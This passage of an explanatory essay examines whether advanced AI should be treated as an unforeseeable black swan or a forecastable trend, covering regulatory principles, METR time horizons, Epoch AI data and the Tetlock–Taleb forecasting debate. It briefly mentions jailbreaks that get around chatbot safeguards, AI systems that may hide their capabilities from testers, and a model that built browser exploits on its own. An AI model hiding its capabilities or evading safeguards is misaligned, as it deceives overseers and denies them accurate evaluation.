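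McAleese also warns against relying too much on any one scenario, because every added detail makes it less likely. AGI is more likely to be created than to be created and take over the world, and a takeover in which it also turns the world into paperclips is less likely still. But improbable scenarios can still be useful. In Edge's *Learning to Expect the Unexpected*, Taleb observes that a harmful black swan happens partly because people don't expect it. Imagining an attack by humans may therefore help prevent it, because defenders who expect it can block it.

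The case for preparing for AI without knowing when it will arrive doesn't depend on calling it a black swan. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this case in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They regard the arrival of dangerous AI as foreseeable and only its date as unknown, so for them it is a white swan. The physicist Leo Szilard warned the US government about nuclear weapons in 1939, though he could not have said that the first one would be ready in six years. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that people who don't know when AI will arrive can't conclude from this that it is far away. Between 2021 and 2023, forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their estimate for the first "truly general AI" from 2049 to 2033.

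An unknown date could also be later than people expect, so ignorance alone doesn't show that anyone should act now. The case for acting now depends on how long safeguards take to build. Suppose that they take five years and that there is a 10% chance of dangerous AI within five years. A government that starts today has a 10% chance of being too late, and every year of delay increases that chance. This reasoning requires at least a very rough estimate of how likely an early arrival is. It also assumes that such AI would be dangerous, which Yudkowsky and Soares treat as known and many experts dispute.

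People can also use unpredictability to argue that there is nothing to worry about. *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (Häggström, 2026) quotes a video in which the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi discusses machines that could build machines smarter than humans. She points out that nobody can say what operations this would take, calls the claim that it is likely by 2030 baseless, and concludes that "we should not be concerned".

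Häggström, a researcher at the same institute in Stockholm, notes that this argument resembles a passage in *The Black Swan*. Taleb imagines a Stone Age thinker who has to forecast the future for the tribe. The forecast will be worthless unless it includes the wheel, but a thinker who can describe a wheel already knows how to build one. Taleb tells the story to encourage humility about predictions, whereas Hattiangadi uses the same difficulty to dismiss the concern altogether. Häggström replies that her argument would apply to every technology that doesn't exist yet. If it were sound, President Roosevelt should have ignored the 1939 letter about nuclear weapons, and economists should stop counting on new technology when they project growth.

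The reply succeeds against the argument as Häggström quotes it. Hattiangadi doesn't use the term "black swan" there, and the video gives one philosopher's view, not an institution's policy. But the video does show that a careful person can go from "nobody can predict this" to "nobody should worry about it".

### Kolt's five principles

Kolt (2023), in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, uses the label for large-scale harms to society that are hard to foresee, such as crop failures caused by AI systems that manage farms. Another of his examples is drug-discovery software repurposed to design chemical weapons. In one experiment, such software designed the nerve agent VX and many other known chemical weapons in less than six hours. Kolt says that unknown unknowns are impossible to forecast reliably, but that this is no reason to overlook them. He proposes five principles for regulators.

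The first is to anticipate and mitigate large-scale harm. Acting early can be much cheaper, it keeps later choices open, and some harms can't be compensated. Kolt imagines attackers who exploit a flaw in the AI systems that control aviation infrastructure and cause a disaster on the scale of September 11. Acting early is difficult because of what scholars call the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new and easy to change, nobody knows what its effects will be, and once the effects are clear, the technology is too entrenched to change easily. Kolt's answer is to get better information. Governments could test the most capable systems themselves or make developers audit their systems and report the results. They could also protect and reward employees who disclose dangers. Kolt believes in black swans and is asking for more of these forms of early warning.

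Kolt's second principle is diversification, which means using measures that are unlikely to fail together. Chip manufacturers and cloud providers could vet their customers. Governments could tax or subsidise developers to encourage spending on safety, and developers could restrict what users do with a powerful model instead of releasing it in full. Kolt also wants more than one regulator, and private auditors that compete for AI companies' business. That competition could weaken audits, since a company that chooses its own auditor may prefer a lenient one.

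The third principle, scalability, requires regulation to keep working as AI systems become more numerous and complex. Kolt doubts that the human overseers required by the EU's AI Act could keep up with systems that operate at great speed and scale. He would rather invest in automated auditing. But auditing software built on the same models it checks might share their blind spots, and would then do little for diversification.

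Under the fourth principle, experimentation, regulators would test their own rules. They might pay members of the public to find flaws in high-risk AI systems, and randomly assign participants different rewards to see which work best. They could then plant flaws to check whether anyone reports them. Kolt thinks this matters because current proposals commit governments to untested measures, such as transparency requirements, without a way to replace them if they fail.

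The last principle is to give worst-case outcomes more weight in cost-benefit analysis. Kolt rejects the ordinary precautionary principle because it neglects what society loses by not using a technology, and restrictions could slow work on safety. He turns instead to the maximin rule, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein summarises as choosing "the policy with the best worst-case outcome". Sunstein considers it a poor guide to most public policy but a useful one when regulators can't assign probabilities to catastrophic risks. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that Sunstein's "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" would justify regulating existential risk from AI without conclusive evidence.

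Suppose light regulation is worth 100 to society if AI proves safe and −1,000 if it doesn't, while strict regulation is worth 60 and −200 in the same cases. Maximin favours strict regulation because its worst case, −200, is better than −1,000. A regulator who compared expected values would choose light regulation if the chance of the bad outcome were below about 5%. Maximin doesn't use that probability, so people who disagree about it can still agree on a policy.

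But maximin also makes the choice depend on the worst case anyone can think of. If a critic points out that strict regulation might delay a vital safety tool, with a possible loss of 1,100, maximin then favors light regulation, however unlikely that delay is. Kolt speaks of giving extra weight to the worst cases, without saying how much, and doesn't propose following the rule mechanically.

Kolt weighs AI's benefits against its risks, while Taleb and colleagues argue in their 2014 paper that no finite benefit can outweigh a risk of ruin. Kolt's other four principles don't depend on AI being a black swan. He notes that learning and adapting are routine for regulators of medicines, aviation and cybersecurity, who mostly deal with known risks.

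### Learning from failures that people survive

Taleb coined the word "antifragile" for things that improve under stress. Ming Jin and Hyunin Lee apply it to AI safety in *Position*. A robust system withstands known disturbances, a resilient one recovers from a shock, and an antifragile one is better after the shock than before.

To measure antifragility, Jin and Lee compare the real-world results of the best available course of action with those of the course that looks best on developers' current understanding, which may be mistaken. They call the difference the "robustness gap". A system is antifragile if the average gap shrinks as developers keep revising their understanding, and fragile if it grows.

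*Position* recommends that outside testers attack AI systems regularly and that developers keep monitoring the systems after release. It also proposes a shared database of vulnerabilities, like the one cybersecurity specialists already use. A developer's claim that a system is safe because it passed one test is a warning sign of fragility.

Jin and Lee argue that black swans are inevitable, based on theorems by Lee and colleagues about distorted perception. Those theorems show that a mistaken picture of the world can lead to catastrophe, but not that developers have such a picture. The practical evidence includes jailbreaks, prompts that get around a chatbot's safeguards and often appear within days of an update. Jailbreaks show that developers keep missing weaknesses, but they are so common that another one would surprise few people.

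Another limit is that people can only learn from failures they survive. Jin and Lee therefore want most stress tests run in simulations or on a small scale, and they present antifragility as an addition to ordinary safeguards. Still, *Dark Speculation* cautions that open-ended testing cannot fully reveal the risks of systems that may hide their capabilities.

### What would happen to forecasting

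Taleb's approach would remove much of the forecasting that institutions do now. Taleb and colleagues criticize both point forecasts and the "superforecasting" tournaments associated with the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has since replied. Contestants typically estimate the probability of a yes-or-no event, such as whether an outbreak will kill more than 1,000 people. Someone can be very good at this and still have no idea whether 2,000 or 20 million people would die, which is what a health service most needs to know.

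The criticism also applies to some early-warning systems. Taleb and his co-authors say that when the exponent is 2 or less, the usual statistics about an alarm system's false alarms and missed events become misleading, and that they know of no ready replacement. Yet in the same paper they call for monitoring at borders and quarantine for travellers from distant places, and a port can do both without estimating the probability of a pandemic.

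The paper also accepts some forecasting. It praises Dutch engineers for designing dykes for extreme sea levels, including levels higher than any on record that are possible according to a statistical model of rare extremes. The engineers estimate how high the water could rise without predicting the year of the flood. They rely on long records of sea levels, and no comparable records exist for AI.

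Taleb's simplest example of preparing without a date comes from financial markets. In February 2026 he told Bloomberg that gains in AI shares depended too much on a few companies. According to Asia Business Daily's *AI Boom Nearing Its End?*, he said markets were underpricing the risk of extreme losses and hedges were essential. A hedge is an investment that gains value when others fall, so its owner doesn't need to know exactly when a crash will come. But hedges usually cost money to maintain, and an investor who thought a crash was 20 years away would probably buy fewer of them.

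Other writers who emphasise unimagined risks still use probabilities. *Dark Speculation* proposes that one group write detailed stories of AI catastrophes and that insurance underwriters independently estimate the likelihood and cost of each. It bases this proposal on an exercise in which the US government asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb in Atlanta containing radioactive caesium. The exercise specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the direction of the wind. Insurers could learn something about what the attack would cost without believing that it was coming. The estimates could still be badly wrong, particularly for AI, because underwriters have so few past losses to compare.

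The label therefore seems more likely to discourage forecasting than the other two kinds of preparation. Kolt asks for more monitoring, Jin and Lee for more testing, and McAleese for more scenarios, while treating predicted dates with suspicion. But institutions with limited budgets have to decide what to do first. If a government can fund either an emergency shutdown procedure that would be ready next year or a ten-year safety research programme, but not both, it needs some idea of how soon dangerous AI might arrive to choose between them.

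## The case for tracking AI as a trend, and how well forecasts have done

A government choosing between a shutdown procedure and a ten-year research programme needs to know only roughly whether dangerous AI is two years away or twenty. People who treat AI as a measurable trend think they can estimate this. Companies install more computing power every year, the cost of a given level of performance falls, and overall measures of ability rise. In their view, these trends are regular enough to plan by, so a government that calls advanced AI a black swan is ignoring public evidence.

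Much of the evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, and METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark (a standard test for AI models) has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 this year would cost about $77 next year and $6 the year after.

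### Two measures of ability

A single benchmark rarely lasts long enough to show a trend. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. The Epoch Capabilities Index addresses this by combining 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates their relative difficulty from models tested on more than one. If several models score 90% on an old test and 20% on a new one, the new test is harder, so a model that scores 60% on it ranks above them, even if it never took the old test.

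The index has no natural unit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150, but neither score corresponds to a particular job the model can do. The index is useful mainly for measuring how fast models improve. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this feature improved by 6 points a year. The record was 169 until November 9, 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174.

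Individual scores are uncertain. Claude Fable 5, which held the record in June 2026, scored 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. At 14 points a year, that interval spans more than five months of progress.

METR measures ability in units that are easier to picture. It pays skilled professionals to complete tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the 50% time horizon is the length of task at which the curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time. In its basic form, the curve is:

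P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

Here t is the time a human needs, H is the horizon, and b determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If H is two hours and b is 1, the model should succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the model works, which is usually much less than two hours. The model's chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's human testers came to each task without background knowledge, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could finish in two hours, and someone who knew the project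 would probably be faster.

Time horizons have doubled about every seven months over the long run. More recently, they have doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours at the end of 2025. Its successor, Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours in February 2026, though the 95% interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours.

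The interval was that wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. Only 19 of its software tasks took people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours on this set of tasks were unreliable. In November it published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to its full title, these capabilities "are getting harder to measure" as well.

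The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more secure than their level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis, allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is only about five months of progress at a doubling time of four months. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested.

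*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) raises a different problem. Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that, among tasks that take humans between about two and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early growth less impressive than it looked. It matters less for current models, because above 30 minutes the relationship between task length and difficulty is close to the one METR assumes.

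### Planning with an uncertain doubling time

Suppose a capability doubles either every four months or every seven, and nobody knows which. After 36 months it will have grown 512-fold in the first case and about 35-fold in the second. A point forecast of its level could therefore be wrong by a factor of almost 15. Taleb rejects point forecasts because of this sort of error.

But a planner may care more about when the capability will reach some dangerous threshold. If the threshold is 64 times today's level, the capability has to double six times, which takes 24 months if it doubles every four months and 42 if it doubles every seven. So even without knowing how capable AI will be in three years, the planner can say that it will cross the threshold within a particular 18-month window.

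| Rise needed | Doublings | Months, if it doubles every 4 | Months, if it doubles every 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-fold | 3 | 12 | 21 |
| 64-fold | 6 | 24 | 42 |
| 512-fold | 9 | 36 | 63 |
| 4,096-fold | 12 | 48 | 84 |

The same arithmetic applies to an epidemic. If cases double every three days, they reach 64 times the starting number after 18 days, and if they double every four days, they get there after 24. A hospital can therefore get a useful estimate of when it will run out of beds, but not of how many patients it will have in two months.

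A mistake about the threshold also shifts the date less than one might expect. If the dangerous level turns out to be 512 times today's instead of 64 times, it arrives 12 to 21 months later. In the example, a shutdown procedure that takes a year to set up would be ready before the 64-fold threshold under either doubling time, while a ten-year research programme would be too late under both. A government could therefore choose between the two measures without settling which doubling time is right. Or it could avoid dates altogether with an if-then commitment, a promise to take a set measure once a defined capability appears.

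All of this assumes that growth continues at a rate somewhere between the two. METR considered fitting an S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off, but its data show no sign of slowing. Because the first half of such a curve looks just like an exponential, tiny changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling, so the trend can't be used to predict where growth will end. If the capability stopped at 50 times today's level, it would never reach the threshold, and there would be no "18-month window".

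The measure also has to track what people fear. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, doubts that time horizons will do this for very long tasks. A team can divide up a project that would take one person a year, whereas ten people can't usefully split an hour of debugging. If most year-long projects are collections of shorter tasks, AI agents that can reliably do 80 hours of work might keep making progress on projects of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because it is hard to divide a project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole. If it works even partly, the important threshold is closer than a simple extrapolation to year-long tasks would suggest.

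### Where the trend leads

People who agree that AI is improving steadily can still disagree about how suddenly the world will change. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research group Forethought, think steady improvement could lead to very rapid acceleration. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they start from the fact that the amount of thinking AI systems can do grows far faster than the number of human researchers. This hardly matters while AI does little of the world's research, but once AI can replace human researchers, total research effort starts to grow at AI's rate.

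A made-up example shows how abrupt the change could be. Suppose AI now does 1% as much research as humans, and its contribution grows tenfold a year while the human contribution grows by 4%. Total research effort would rise by about 13% in the first year, 83% in the second and more than fivefold in the third, even though neither growth rate changed. Someone watching only the total would see very little before the end of the first year.

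MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that this could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. At ten times the speed, the 13 days of the Cuban missile crisis would become 31 hours. They still think planning can help. They list problems that a fast transition would raise, including new weapons, small groups seizing power, the moral status of digital minds and the ownership of resources in space. They then sort these by whether people need to act in advance. Some can wait until better AI is available to help, but others need earlier action because whoever gets ahead first may settle them for everyone else. That early work includes creating checks on the concentration of power and tools that help people reason well.

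Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes between inventing a method, building products that use it, and the slower process in which people adopt those products and reorganise their work around them. They mainly compare AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came when they redesigned their factories to give each machine its own motor, which took about 40 years. A technology can be "normal" in their sense and still be as important as electricity.

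They also favour preparation, but they want it to make societies better able to absorb accidents and misuse as these happen. They oppose drastic restrictions intended to keep powerful models in a few hands. Neither pair's argument depends on AI being a black swan.

The main disagreement is whether slow adoption also holds back AI research itself. A hospital may need decades to reorganise around AI, but an AI company can immediately use a new model to work on the next one. The acceleration MacAskill and Moorhouse describe could therefore begin inside a few companies while most of the economy carried on as usual. It would still face physical limits, since many experiments take time whoever designs them.

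The best evidence on how much AI is speeding up AI research comes from inside Anthropic, and outsiders can't check most of it. METR published an assessment of the company in November 2026, which Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors.) METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's research work probably accounts for most of the speed-up. It saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

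METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. An outside evaluator with that much access is still a better source than a company's own announcement, but METR's figure of two is an estimate from evidence that the public can't see.

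Other results from the same month support Narayanan and Kapoor. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised to see them fall short on open-ended tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

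Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap using data OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI. Naam compares the length of task that models complete with 80% success in this work to the length expected from their scores on the Epoch index. The expected lengths are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. The gap is larger still for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years.

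A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If horizons in real work grow as fast as those on METR's tests, they are 20 months behind at the faster rate and 35 months behind at the slower one. That would delay the trend but not end it. Naam also finds that the horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations predict, which is more damaging because it implies that the delay is getting longer. Four months is a short period, though, and METR has always cautioned that its tidy tasks are easier for AI than messy professional work.

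### How earlier forecasts turned out

Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic observed in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that a model's overall error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but particular skills can appear much more suddenly. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got under 1% of three-digit additions right. A version with 13 billion got 8%, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. A developer could have predicted the full model's overall error quite accurately without knowing that it would be able to add.

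Wei and colleagues (2022) called such skills "emergent" in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* because nobody could predict them by extrapolating from smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps often come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose a test requires a ten-digit answer and gives credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time, independently, will answer correctly about 0.1% of the time. That rises to about 3% when the model gets each digit right 70% of the time, and to 35% at 90%, so steady improvement in the underlying skill can look like a sudden jump in the test score.

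This helps forecasters, who can look for the smoother measure underneath. But a ten-step recipe for a weapon may also work only if every step is right, in which case a sudden jump in the score reflects a real jump in danger. Forecasters would also need to know in advance which skill to measure.

The Forecasting Research Institute began the broadest test of people's forecasts in the same year. It was a tournament on existential risk between experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the institute scored the questions whose answers had become known. Both groups had underestimated AI. Across four questions about AI's performance on tests, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts had given 24.6%. Superforecasters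 had put the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts had put it at 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

Four questions are a small sample, and they aren't independent, because a general improvement in AI would affect all of them. The institute also found no clear link between accuracy on the early questions and beliefs about long-term danger, so the scores are of little use in judging who is right about existential risk. Still, the errors were large and all in the same direction, and a planner who relied on these forecasters in 2022 would have overestimated the time available.

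Forecasters who follow the trend closely have made smaller errors, in both directions. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had taken seriously the possibility that models would reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was little more than two hours. The doubling time that year was about 135 days, down from 185 in 2024 and about 210 historically, so progress had sped up, but without the large jump some arguments suggested. METR's estimates passed eight hours in February 2026, about six months after the August date.

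Cotra's error went the other way. In January 2026 she predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. The long-run trend alone would have given slightly under 20 hours, but she raised her estimate because growth seemed to be speeding up. By early March, after the results for Opus 4.6, she thought that forecast was much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. If her revised guess is right, the January forecast was too low by a factor of four, or about eight months of growth if the horizon doubles every four months.

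Cotra followed the trend, and progress still outpaced her forecasts. Part of the reason is that several curves may fit the same data equally well. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight curves. It fitted each one to early data, checked the predictions against later results, then added another data point and repeated the process. Three of four measures showed that progress had accelerated. Across those three, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest.

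Several faster-growing curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the researchers could not determine the exact growth rate. One of the curves they tested rises to infinity at a finite date. Curves with similar forecasts for the next six months can therefore differ completely over the next ten years. The fourth measure, from a coding test that allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Developers have not trained models for those conditions. The three measures that did show acceleration rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers automatically and developers can easily train models to do better.

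The switch to reasoning models also shows how badly a trend can fail. Someone who started from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 130 in June 2024 and added 6 points a year would have expected a record of about 144 in November 2026. The actual record, set by Claude Fable 5.2, was 174, which the old trend would not have reached until late 2031. The new trend of 14 points a year was far more accurate. Starting from Claude Fable 5's score in June 2026, it gives about 168 for November, so Claude Fable 5.2 was only about five months ahead of the trend.

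Bogaart and colleagues say that AI's contribution to AI research could be accelerating progress, but that this score is "just one data point". The score could reflect an unusually good model or the beginning of another break like the one in 2024. A planner will need to see how the next few models score to tell which.

Long-range forecasts still vary widely. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a panel's forecasts from April and May of that year for when AI will outperform top professionals, those at the 90th percentile, in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Nobody can score these forecasts yet. They are also less at odds with the recent acceleration than they look, because a single occupation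 in which AI still fell short would delay the date, and AI could become very dangerous long before then. A government would learn little from a median of 2050 about when AI might help design a pathogen.

### What is easier and harder to forecast

Computing power is the easiest of these quantities to forecast because chip factories and data centres take years to build and companies usually announce them in advance. Even so, growth in new capacity slowed from about sixfold a year in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Extending the 2023 rate for three years would have given a forecast of a 216-fold rise, compared with about 16-fold at the slower rate. Growth rates also depend on what the forecaster counts. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an estimate that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

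A broad index of ability comes next. It depends on computing power but also on new methods, which nobody announces years ahead. Combining 41 benchmarks removes much of the noise, since a model that does unexpectedly well on one test may do badly on another. It doesn't remove the error caused by a new training method that raises many scores at once, as happened in 2024. Between such jumps, forecasts of the index have been off by only months.

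Progress on single benchmarks is much less regular. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test set in unfamiliar game-like environments, in March 2026, humans could solve every environment and the best AI models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one. Someone who had correctly predicted a large rise in general ability could easily have missed this jump, because scores on a particular test depend heavily on whether companies work on it and what tools they give the model. Anyone forecasting when AI would solve ARC-AGI-3 would also have had to specify which setup counted.

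Particular breakthroughs are harder still to predict. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about which problems computers can approximately solve. *The Mathocalypse* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, described the wave of results. In November came an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which carry a $1 million reward each.

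Forecasters had thought such a result possible, but mostly expected it much later. In the first round of an expert survey that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in 2025, the median expert gave about a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. That is about 6% a year if the chance is the same each year. Events with a 6% chance sometimes happen, so this result doesn't prove the experts wrong, but it resembles their error over the Mathematical Olympiad. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was a grey swan to anyone who shared the experts' view, because they had identified this kind of event but thought it unlikely so soon.

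The general trend suggested that AI would soon prove harder theorems. Nobody could have told from it that the Riemann hypothesis would be solved before P versus NP, another Millennium Prize problem, which was still open in late November. A mathematics department could have prepared for the general change, for instance by rethinking what its doctoral students should work on, without guessing which problem would be solved first.

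Social harms are the hardest to forecast, because they depend on what people do as well as on what AI can do. Cyberattacks are one example. Software companies often publish a security fix before it reaches their users, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. Bogaart and colleagues describe an offline test in which GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, did this on its own for six recent versions of Firefox. It built web pages that could steal files from a visitor's computer, at about $1,000 per version. It failed against Chrome, though a stronger model or better instructions might succeed. Epoch AI expects more of these attacks, but the number of victims will depend on how many criminals try them and how quickly companies respond.

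A sound forecast of what AI will be able to do can still lead to a poor forecast of its effects. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they could within five years, or perhaps ten. Software did become very good at reading many kinds of scan, but nine years later American hospitals were still short of radiologists. A health ministry that had followed his advice would have made the shortage worse. The makers of Firefox have an easier decision, because getting security fixes to users faster would help regardless of how many attackers there turn out to be.

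## Whether planning needs probabilities

Most precautions against advanced AI are more expensive than faster security fixes, and many would help only in a particular kind of crisis. Planners have to choose among them, and risk researchers disagree about whether planners can choose sensibly without judging how likely each crisis is.

The best-known version of this disagreement is an exchange between Taleb and Philip Tetlock in the *International Journal of Forecasting*. It began when Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo called the use of forecasting tournaments to assess extreme risks a "masquerade".

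### The exchange between Tetlock and Taleb

In *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied that Taleb was blaming the forecasting tournaments for failing at something they had never attempted. US intelligence agencies sponsored them to help analysts with questions that events would soon settle, such as whether the Assad regime in Syria would collapse in 2013. The organisers chose events that experts considered 10% to 90% likely. On more than 400 questions over four years, the superforecasting team's error scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its rivals, which included a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information. Tetlock and his co-authors compare Taleb to someone who dismisses a way of improving eyesight by 30% because people still can't spot predators miles away.

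Their main argument uses signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell real threats from harmless ones from the willingness to raise an alarm. Suppose forecasters score every possible threat by how dangerous it looks. Real threats get higher scores on average, but some harmless ones score highly too. Wherever a government sets the alarm level, it will probably miss some real threats and raise some false alarms. If it lowers the level, it will catch more real threats but also raise more false alarms. Better forecasters reduce the overlap between the two groups, so the government gets fewer false alarms for the same number of real threats caught. Tetlock and colleagues illustrate this with hypothetical figures, roughly based on tournament results:

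| Real threats caught | False alarms with skilled forecasters | False alarms with ordinary forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

The false-alarm figures are percentages of the harmless threats. On this view, Tetlock's research and Taleb's warnings complement each other. Tetlock tries to improve forecasters' skill, while Taleb argues for a lower threshold for raising the alarm because missing a catastrophe is far worse than a false alarm. Tetlock and his co-authors consider the choice of threshold a value judgement for policymakers.

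The same figures suggest that forecasting skill matters least at the alarm threshold Taleb would choose. Suppose 1,000 possible threats come up and 10 of them are real. A government that is content to catch five will get about 158 false alarms from skilled forecasters and 307 from ordinary ones, so skill roughly halves the number. If it insists on catching practically all ten, it will get about 891 from skilled forecasters or 950 from ordinary ones, and will be preparing for almost every possible threat in either case.

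No government can afford to prepare for every possible disaster, and Tetlock and his co-authors point out that serious contingency planning becomes "very expensive very fast". Governments have to set priorities, which depend partly on what somebody thinks is likely, even if nobody states it as a number. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo themselves dismiss some warnings as frivolous, and Tetlock and his co-authors ask how anyone can do this without judging those warnings improbable. If nobody may make such judgements, anyone with a frightening enough story could block a technology, such as genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider.

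Taleb restricts extreme precaution to harms that multiply. That restriction doesn't separate a plausible engineered pandemic from a far-fetched one, so Tetlock's argument is stronger on this point.

He and his co-authors also concede that they expect training and selection to improve forecasts less as events become rarer, with the benefit eventually falling towards zero. Nobody knows how rare an event has to be before skill stops helping. Statisticians have since developed better checks, and *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) describes ways to tell whether forecasts give too much or too little weight to extreme outcomes. But these checks compare forecasts with past outcomes, and there have been no AI catastrophes of the kind people most fear.

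Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, rejected the idea that the two approaches are complementary. They put into a formula Taleb's earlier complaint that the probability of crossing a threshold says little about the harm beyond it. If P(x) is the probability that an outbreak kills more than x people, then outbreaks above a threshold K contribute this much to the average death toll:

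G = K × P(K) + ∫ P(x) dx, with the integral running from K to infinity

Suppose there is a 1% chance that an outbreak kills more than 1,000 people. The first 1,000 deaths add 1,000 × 1%, or 10 deaths, to the expected harm. The amount added by deaths beyond the first 1,000 depends on how fat the tail is. In a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of 2, they add another 10 deaths, but with an exponent of 1.1 they add 100. Forecasters in a tournament could therefore estimate the 1% perfectly and leave most of the expected harm unmeasured. If large outbreaks become rarer but the worst ones become deadlier, the expected harm can rise even as the probability falls.

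Taleb and colleagues also object to talk of false alarms, because "warning is not predicting". People who insure their houses aren't predicting a fire, and they haven't made a mistake if no fire happens. Taleb and colleagues end their rejoinder by challenging Tetlock to say whether refining the probability of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would make a difference in any practical situation.

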